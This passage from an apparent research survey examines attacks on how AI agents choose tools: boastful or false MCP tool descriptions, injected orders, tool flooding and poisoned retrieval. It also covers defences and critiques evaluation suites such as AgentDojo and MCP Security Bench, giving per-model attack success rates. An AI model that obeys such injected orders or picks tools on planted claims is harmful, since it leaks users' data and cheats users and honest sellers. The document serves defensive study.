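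| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the effect of the fixed suffix, which consists mainly of boasts. It worked less well against ToolTweak, whose attacking model had instructions to put the bias into claims that sound factual. On Qwen and Llama, the adapted attack did as well as the original had without a defence. Paraphrasing also left the tools' names unchanged, although Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence which tool the model chooses.

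The effect of paraphrasing on accuracy is unknown. Sneh and colleagues measured how evenly agents spread their choices, not whether the agents completed fewer tasks or the paraphrases lost useful details. On five models, paraphrasing made the distribution more even for 60% to 88% of the tools, but on Llama it did so for only 42%. An even distribution is a sensible goal for five equivalent services, but a poor one if some are better than others.

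Sneh and colleagues also tried to filter descriptions by perplexity. Using GPT-2, they found that the attacker's descriptions were on average more predictable than the originals, though the two groups overlapped almost completely. Rejecting unpredictable text would therefore miss the attacker's descriptions, while rejecting very predictable text would also remove clearly written honest ones. The attacker's descriptions were also much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues did not test a filter based on both, and it might mainly detect AI-written text, which honest publishers also use.

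Paraphrasing a tool's description works only if the publisher's facts are true. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead discards the publisher's description and writes a new one from the tool's source code, in three stages.

1. A program finds the code that the tool can actually reach, and a language model removes parts that the tool never uses.
2. A language model describes what remains. Before this, the system deletes all comments, cuts names in the code to 20 characters and filters out promotional words, because an attacker could hide claims there.
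3. An agent tests the description by running the tool, and the system removes claims that fail.

The last stage matters because the model can misread code. In one case it wrote that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The test run produced an error, so the system corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tried this on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 87.7% of 208 tasks with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the originals. The comparison may have favoured the new descriptions, because half of the tasks came from them, but there is no sign of a loss in accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash, each new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to produce.

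The new descriptions also helped agents recognise worse tools. Ye and colleagues paired 12 tools with damaged copies. Agents picked the copy 42% of the time if it lacked security checks, 19% if it lacked one feature and about 14% if it lacked two. Choosing at random would give 50%, so missing security checks, which a user may never notice, affected the agents' choices much less than a missing feature.

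An attacker spent 15 rounds renaming functions and variables to make a tool sound better. The tool's selection rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%, with no upward trend. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but a real attacker would publish the best version. However, each round had only about 48 tasks, so the best of 15 rounds would probably exceed 60% by luck alone.

The method needs the source code, and it assumes that the code itself does nothing malicious. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because these were remote or required a paid account. The thief's flight tool runs on the thief's own server, so the method could not examine it. Even with the code, an accurate description of a booking function would not reveal what the thief later does with the passport numbers.

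### Choosing by performance or by lot

Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can help only partly, because nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or a decentralised protocol. They did not build or test such a system.

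A performance record would help against false claims that users eventually discover. If the "refundable" fares turn out not to be refundable, complaints will lower the tool's score. But the record needs a lot of data. A catalogue would need about 430 bookings through each of two services to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 95% success rate and a 90% one.

A defence based on a tool's record would not help against harm that nobody observes. The thief's tool books real flights, so its record could be perfect. The thief could also run many agents that report successful bookings. Or a publisher could behave well until its record is good and then change, an attack that *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies. Scanning such a publisher's server before installation would be too early to catch the change, as it was with AIR's skill.

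*TrustShiftProbe* proposes a monitor, SHIELD, that learns what a server's responses look like during its initial period of good behaviour and compares later responses with them. It doesn't require the correct answers. It could detect a fare service whose results suddenly change, but not one that has copied passport numbers from the beginning.

If several tools really are equivalent, the agent can choose among them at random. Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model, Qwen3 14B, read the list and return the set S of tools that can do the task. The software then draws one at random, so each has a chance of

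1/|S|

where |S| is the number of tools in the set. Superlatives and list position no longer matter once a tool is in S. False claims still do, because the small model judges ability from the descriptions. It can also be biased itself, by leaving out suitable tools or letting in unsuitable ones.

Drawing a tool at random also lets the thief improve their odds by publishing more tools. If the thief owns m tools in S and honest publishers own n, the thief's chance of being chosen is m/(m + n). Drawing a publisher first and then one of that publisher's tools would fix this, as long as the thief can't easily pose as several publishers. But even a fair draw gives the thief one booking in five, so it suits weather forecasts better than tasks that involve passport numbers, for which a short list of checked services is safer.

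### Answering from each document separately

An agent that gathers evidence can combine several sources instead of picking one. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have a model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. One of their methods keeps only the keywords that occur in enough of the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from them. For some questions, they can prove that the result stays correct whatever the poisoned passages contain.

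The proof assumes that the attacker controls only a small number k′ of the k passages. A simple vote shows why. Suppose that without an attack the right answer gets n_1 votes and the most common wrong answer gets n_2. By replacing k′ passages, the attacker can take at most k′ votes from the right answer and give k′ to the wrong one. The right answer is safe if

n_1 − n_2 > 2k′

If five passages all support the right answer, the vote can still return it after an attacker replaces two of them, but not three. The vote offers no protection if the attacker has filled the whole list, or controls the search engine and shows only one side. Usman's warning to agents about one-sided selection hardly helped either, because it did not supply the missing evidence.

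An invented restaurant that appears on a single public page, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, would get only one vote. But so would a good restaurant that only one reviewer knows about, so the agent would tend to recommend places that are already popular. Reading passages separately also takes more model calls and can fail when the answer requires combining facts from two documents.

### Protection against injected orders

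Some of these defences also stop instructions that an attacker has planted in text. The table separates instructions in tool descriptions from those on web pages, because most tool defences never check web pages.

| Defence | Order in a tool description | Order on a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and signatures | Help to trace the publisher, but don't stop the order | No effect |
| Hash of the approved description | Stops an order added after approval | No effect |
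| Publisher cap or reputation ranking | Helps only if it keeps the tool off the list | No effect on pages unless the search engine uses it too |
| Paraphrasing | May remove the order, if the rewriting model doesn't obey it | No effect, as tested |
| Description written from code | Removes the order | No effect |
| Random choice among capable tools | Stops most orders to pick a tool, if the small model ignores them | No effect |
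| Separate answers from each document | Not designed for this | Limits the order to one answer |

The evidence for writing tool descriptions from code comes from seven public attacks, five of which used orders to the agent. None of the attacks' suspicious wording appeared in the new descriptions. Ye and colleagues checked only the text and did not rerun the attacks, but an agent given the new descriptions would not see the orders and so could not obey them.

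Random choice also blocks tool shadowing in Blankenstein and colleagues' design. The main model, which makes the call, receives only the tool drawn at random, so the descriptions of the other tools never reach it. For the planted refund page, the traveller mostly still needs the defences against injection, such as CaMeL or least privilege.

### Newcomers, bought reputations and the catalogue's owner

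Reputation scores protect users by making unknown publishers less likely to be chosen, but most unknown publishers are honest. Under Jawad and Brunel's formula, if a catalogue gave a new flight service the same reputation as the attacker, 0.3, the service would need a similarity score 0.30 higher than an established rival's to rank equally. Stacklok's criteria for its MCP registry include minimums for stars, maintainers and signs of community support, with separate labels for verified and experimental servers. A good new tool may not meet any of these minimums yet, and it can't build a performance record until agents use it.

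A catalogue could reserve a few percent of requests for new tools, but some of those requests would go to tools built to steal data. It would be safer to start new tools on requests that contain no personal data. For example, a new flight service could quote fares for a few months before it received any passport numbers. Honest publishers would lose some bookings, and a patient thief could still steal data later, but the thief would first have to pay to run a working service for months.

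Attackers can also buy or fake the reputation signals that newcomers lack. Shen and Sood bought GitHub stars for their experiment, and Silverfort added 20,000 fake downloads to its skill. Reputation is more trustworthy if it depends on things that take money or time to produce, such as completed bookings by verified customers. Even then, an attacker could buy a respected service along with its record, so a change of owner should trigger a new review.

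All of these measures give more power to whoever runs the catalogue. Under its directory terms, Anthropic has no obligation to list a server and may remove one. It needs these powers to exclude a thief, but a catalogue's owner could also use them to exclude a competitor. An owner that sold flights could even poison the selection itself by giving its own service a reputation of 1 and a rival 0.3, and users would see only a ranked list. Publishing the scores and the reasons for each removal would make such favouritism easier to detect, but MCP has no standard record of decisions to admit a server, according to *Attested Tool-Server Admission*.

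## What evaluation suites measure and what they miss

Researchers usually test defences on a shared suite of simulated tasks and attacks, so a defence can score well without facing some kinds of attack. For example, in *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist prompt injection and tested them on two suites, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Attacks written in advance almost never succeeded, and on AgentDojo, attacks that adapted to the agent succeeded in at most 10% of cases. These are strong results against injected instructions, but they don't show whether the agents would use a booking tool run by a passport thief, because neither suite has the agent choose among several tools that can do the same job.

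### How the main suites are built

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Each case starts with the tool's output already in the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to find or call the tool, and only the agent's next steps count.

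*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the agent carry out whole tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. It included 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps the researchers put the attacker's text where the agent will read it. After each run, a short program checks what has changed, such as whether money has left an account. The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user task and attack.

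Later suites covered more of the agent. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also attacked the system prompt, the user's request and the agent's memory, using 400 attack tools. MCPTox, described earlier, tests poisoned tool descriptions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,000 cases on working MCP tools. Its 405 malicious tools are altered versions of 304 benign ones. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) used language models to generate 28 simulated systems with 512 tools. The resulting suite, ToolHazard-Bench, has 87 tasks that take more than 15 steps on average.

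| Suite | Location of the attacker's text | When an attack succeeds | Tests selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Output of a tool the agent has already called | The agent calls a harmful tool and, in cases of theft, also sends the data on | No |
| AgentDojo | Emails, files and other data that the task requires | The simulated system ends up as the attacker wanted | No |
| Agent Security Bench | User's request, tool output, memory or system prompt | The agent uses the attacker's tools | Only through orders |
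| MCPTox | Description of a tool the agent need not call | A legitimate tool does the harm | No |
| MCP Security Bench | A tool's name, description, parameters or output, or a retrieved file | Files, processes or logs show the harm | Only combined with another attack |
| ToolHazard-Bench | Data that the agent reads when nobody attacks | The final state meets the attacker's conditions | No |

Agent Security Bench mostly tests whether an agent takes a new action rather than how it selects tools. An attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tool, but the attacker's text orders the agent to use it, often for something the user never wanted, such as deleting a customer database.

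MCPTox counts an attack as a failure if the agent calls the attacker's own tool instead of a legitimate one, because such an attack isn't stealthy. These calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks that Wang and colleagues analysed. They acknowledge that such a call is highly risky, and it would be a complete success for the passport thief.

The label "tool selection" in ToolHazard-Bench could also mislead. Mou and colleagues use it for one of the six ways they word their injected orders, but the attacker's goal is still an action the user didn't request. The wording does matter, though. GPT-5 carried out the attacker's task in 59.1% of cases with the "tool selection" wording, compared with 1.2% with a basic combination of older injection phrases.

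### Preference manipulation in the MCP Security Bench

Of these suites, the MCP Security Bench comes closest to testing poisoned selection, because two of its attacks target the choice of tool. In *name collision*, the attacker gives a tool the name of a legitimate one plus a version number. In *preference manipulation*, the attacker copies a legitimate tool's description and adds to the front the same claim MPMA used, that the tool is the best in the world. The legitimate tool is also available in both attacks.

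Getting the malicious tool picked does not count as success, so Zhang and colleagues combine each of these attacks with another that does visible harm. The tool may request a parameter the task doesn't need (in these tests, the name of the agent's model), return a false error message containing an order, or return text that imitates a new request from the user. The suite's twelve attack types are five single attacks and seven combinations. The table shows success rates for most of the relevant ones.

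| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in a tool description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Order in a retrieved file | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Extra parameter | 76.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Preference manipulation and extra parameter | 42.5% | 86.3% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| False error | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
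| Preference manipulation and false error | 30.4% | 1.3% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Imitated user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 91.8% |
| Preference manipulation and imitated user | 32.4% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 53.8% |

On average, the three combinations with preference manipulation succeeded more often than attacks that put an order in a tool description or a retrieved file. This doesn't show that boasts work better than orders, because each combined rate also depends on the harm that follows. With GPT-5, the same boast succeeded 86.3% of the time when the harm was an extra parameter, but only 1.3% and 0.0% of the time with the other two harms. GPT-5 almost never fell for those two, false errors and imitated users, even when the attacker's tool was the only one for the task, so their low rates don't show which tool it preferred. The 86.3% rate shows that it usually called the boastful tool.

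One could estimate how often the agent chose the poisoned tool by dividing each combined rate by the rate for the same harm without an honest competitor. The averages give 56%, 77% and 71%, compared with 50% for an even choice between two copies. But for GPT-4o-mini the results are 5%, 77% and 59%, although the boast was identical. The model can see an extra parameter before it chooses, which may make it less likely to pick that tool, while the other two harms appear only in the output. The samples are also small, since the percentages imply about 80 cases for each combination and model. A count of which tool the agent called would have been more useful than these estimates.

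The tests also lack a control in which the attacker's copy makes no boast. The nearest substitute is name collision with a false error, which succeeded in 14.6% of cases on average. Preference manipulation with the same false error succeeded in 30.4%, so the boast may have roughly doubled the success rate. The added version number could also have influenced the choice.

### What the designs leave out

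Most of these suites measure the risk from text that has already reached the agent, because they put the attacker's text where the agent is certain, or nearly certain, to read it. Mou and colleagues started with 51 simulated systems and kept the 28 in which the agent would come across a planted text during its task. This makes sense for measuring obedience, because an agent can't obey what it hasn't read. But it sets P(read) in the injection chain to 1, whereas Chang and colleagues found that a retriever never returned their malicious texts among the top five results without special tuning.

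AgentDojo and ToolHazard-Bench give the agent about 19 candidate tools for a typical task, with no catalogue to search. Suites that measure ability do include a search step. *MagicSelector* (2026), for example, uses ToolBench, which has 16,464 programming interfaces, and ToolRet, which tests large-scale tool retrieval. Neither suite includes attackers, so Shi and colleagues, and Jawad and Brunel, had to add their own to ToolBench.

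Agent Security Bench's memory attacks include a retrieval step, in which the agent looks up plans from earlier tasks. These attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, compared with 27.6% for instructions planted in tool outputs. The agents may have seldom retrieved the poisoned plans, or they may have retrieved them and ignored them. The success rate doesn't show which happened, and each case would need a different defence.

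Scoring by forbidden actions creates another blind spot. In the MCP Security Bench's extra-parameter test, the attacker's tool was the only one for the task, yet GPT-5 completed 96.3% of tasks. The suite must therefore have counted calls to the attacker's tool as completing the task. Zhang and colleagues combine an agent's usefulness and safety in one score:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

where PUA is the share of tasks completed under attack and ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose an agent books every flight through the thief's tool, which asks only for the details that any airline needs. Under this kind of scoring, it completes every task, takes no forbidden action and gets a perfect 100%.

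*ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) scores the route an agent takes while the user's task stays the same. When instructed to put efficiency first, Qwen3-32B made calls outside the intended route in 29.2% of cases. A routing policy reduced this to 4.2% and the share of cases in which the agent skipped a safety tool from 26.7% to 1.7%. The pressure came from the task conditions rather than a seller's description, but the same kind of scoring could catch a booking through an unapproved service, even if the booking itself went smoothly.

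A realistic test of tool selection also needs several legitimate tools that compete with each other. The MCP Security Bench has only one legitimate original for each copy with a boastful description, as did most of the tests by Dai and colleagues. The length of the list matters too. Without an attack, the agents tested by Dai and colleagues picked the correct tool in 81.7% of cases from a list of 10, but in only 62.5% from a list of 40. A suite with a long list has to measure these ordinary mistakes first, or it will count them as effects of the attack. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* comes closer to the conditions of a real catalogue, because its agent chooses among several plausible skills from the same field.

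Existing suites count each run as a success or a failure for the attacker, but a seller can profit from a small shift across many users. If an agent handles a million flight requests a month, raising a tool's selection rate from 20% to 25% brings its seller 50,000 more bookings a month. A test would need about 1,100 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. With 80 cases per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more when selection rates are near 50%.

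Evaluation suites also usually keep the surrounding evidence fixed. In AgentDojo, the attacker can add text to an email or a web page but can't hide half of a hotel's reviews. Such a suite doesn't cover an attack like the one in Usman's audit, which changes only the selection of genuine documents.

Some newer tests change the evidence an agent sees. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool returns false data while the original tables stay intact, so the correct answer is known. The test records separately whether the agent checks the data, accepts the false answer and recovers. Agents sometimes accepted the false conclusion even after a fresh check, especially if the check was also corrupted. An agent's habit of checking its sources is therefore weak evidence that it will reject false data.

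Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, in *Agent-Fence*, count a wrong answer as a security failure if they can trace it to the attacker's material. They tested eight agent designs, all using the same model, on 91 factual questions. Poisoned retrieval caused failures in 47% of runs on average, compared with less than 20% for attacks that relied mainly on prompts. This broad definition of failure may account for part of the difference. The attacker also put the false passages in otherwise relevant documents, so the results give little evidence of how hard it would be to get them retrieved.

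Few suites would reveal that a defence harms honest sellers. Most record how many tasks the agent completes, and that number can stay the same when a defence steers the agent away from a good new service. The MCP Security Bench tested a detector that lowered the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7% and the share of completed tasks from 56.5% to 48.9%. These figures don't show which honest tools were called less often. Dhouib and colleagues point out that an agent can also get a low attack success rate by ending its tasks early, so even the simplest security score should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

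AgentDyn, a suite of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, is a partial model for a suite that tests poisoned selection. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions loses points. A selection suite would need a similar test for how defences treat honest sellers, such as tools with true and attractive descriptions.

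Honest sellers can also be the direct target. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers a publisher who writes about a competitor in its own catalogue entry. The entry passes the platform's integrity checks because it comes from a genuine account, has a valid signature, and contains no instructions. The competitor can't edit the text. A suite without competing honest tools can't measure how much such a claim harms the competitor.

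### The case for scoring forbidden actions

Existing suites concentrate on forbidden actions for good reason. Sending money to a stranger, for example, is wrong whatever the user prefers, and a program can check whether it happened. Debenedetti and colleagues chose such checks over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Fixed checks also make results easier to compare between laboratories.

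A bad choice is harder to define, because one traveller may want the cheapest flight while another wants a company they know. If five services are equally good, no single choice is wrong, and only the pattern across many requests can reveal a bias. A suite that marked only one of the five as correct would penalise agents for harmless differences.

Automatic checks have their own errors, though. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares what simulated tools are described as doing with what they do. At least five of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change something in its simulated systems didn't behave as described. In a clinical suite, a tool reported writing to a patient's record when it had written nothing, and the grader accepted the report as evidence. That suite's scores therefore show whether the agent sent the right request, not whether any record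 changed.

Researchers have set a standard for judging an agent's choices in two ways. *Loyal Agents* (2026) derives a baseline decision from clean evidence and the user's stated constraints, then checks whether an agent that has seen manipulated evidence makes exactly the same decision. Anyone can repeat this check, but it counts an equally good alternative as wrong. *Toolflation* (2026) runs real tools and ranks them by how many questions they answer. It also compares each seller's claims with the evidence the seller had and the results the tool returns, to distinguish honest mistakes from claims the seller had no grounds for.

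A ranking of flight-booking services would have to account for price, refund terms and what each service does with passport numbers. Suite designers can avoid most disputes over the ranking by making one option clearly worse. If two services sell the same seat on the same terms and one charges $30 more, almost any traveller who knew this would choose the cheaper one.

### A matched test of orders, claims and flooding

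To compare types of attack fairly, a suite should vary only the attacker's method. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, did this for the location of an injected instruction. They put identical text in either the output or the description of an attacker's tool and left the rest of AgentDojo unchanged. Moving the text from the output to the description raised attack success on Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% but lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. Among the 13 models tested, 45% of pairs swapped rank between the two locations, so a ranking based on one location poorly predicts the ranking for the other.

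Their design does not fully separate an agent's choice of tool from its obedience to instructions in the tool's output, because the agent sees that output only after calling the tool. Unless the task always requires the attacker's tool, some of the difference between models could come from how often each one calls it.

A similar test could cover selection. The attacker's goal would always be to obtain the traveller's passport number through a flight booking. The suite would run each request against the same large catalogue, with a working retriever and at least four good honest flight services, in four versions:

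- The thief's tool has a plain description.
- The description also orders the agent to choose this tool.
- The description instead adds a false claim about refundable fares.
- The thief publishes 50 tools with plain descriptions.

The plain version is the control and provides the starting rate needed to calculate a measure such as normalised improvement. The false claim has to concern something the traveller cares about because, as *Standing, Not Truth* points out, a claim works only if it reaches the agent and bears on the criterion for the choice. The suite should also shuffle the retrieved list to remove the effect of position.

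For each version a, the suite would report the three factors of the selection chain separately. With flooding, "retrieved" means that at least one of the thief's tools is on the list, and the suite would also report how often the thief's tools fill the whole list, called top-k domination. The suite should measure harm from a log of who received the passport number. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how a security test can report an outcome that its own treatment label partly defines. That would happen here if the suite counted every run with a malicious description as harmful.

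The user's average loss over n requests is

L_a = (1/n) Σ_q [u(q, t*_q) − u(q, t_q)]

where t_q is the tool the agent used for request q, t*_q is the best honest tool for that request, and u is the value of the result to the user. The best honest tool has to come from the whole catalogue. If it came only from the retrieved list, a flood that hid every good service would appear to cost the user nothing.

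The next table uses invented figures to show how the results would look. The last column concerns a different seller, who uses the same four methods and is chosen just as often. This seller keeps passport numbers safe but charges $30 more than the honest services, which are all equally good.

| Version | Retrieved | Chosen when retrieved | Number stolen when chosen | Number stolen overall | Average overpayment |
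|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 80% | 20% | 90% | 14.4% | $4.80 |
| Order | 60% | 50% | 90% | 27.0% | $9.00 |
| False claim | 80% | 60% | 90% | 43.2% | $14.40 |
| Flooding | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81.0% | $27.00 |

For the false claim, the thief steals a number in 43.2% of requests (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). The overpriced seller wins 48% of requests (0.8 × 0.6), which costs travellers an average of $14.40 per request (0.48 × $30). A suite that counted only forbidden actions would measure this seller's attack success rate as zero in every row.

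The separate columns also show where a defence could help. In this example, the order makes the tool more likely to be chosen but harder to retrieve, because the added text has little to do with flights. Flooding increases both rates. A publisher cap would mainly limit flooding, while a rule about which services may receive passport numbers would lower the theft rate in every row.

Suppose a developer trains the model to ignore orders in tool descriptions, so that it chooses the tool with the order only as often as the plain one. The theft rate in that row falls from 27.0% to 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 10.8%, and a suite that tested only orders would show a 60% reduction. The other rows don't change, so a thief who switched to a false claim would still get the passport number in 43.2% of requests.

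A fifth version would check the effect on honest sellers. In it, only one honest service offers refundable fares, and it advertises them truthfully. Suppose the agent picks this service for 70% of the travellers who need a refundable ticket. If the developer then removes all claims about refunds from the descriptions, the false claim stops working, but the honest service's share might also fall to 20%. Half of these travellers would then lose the refundable ticket they asked for, even though nobody had attacked them.
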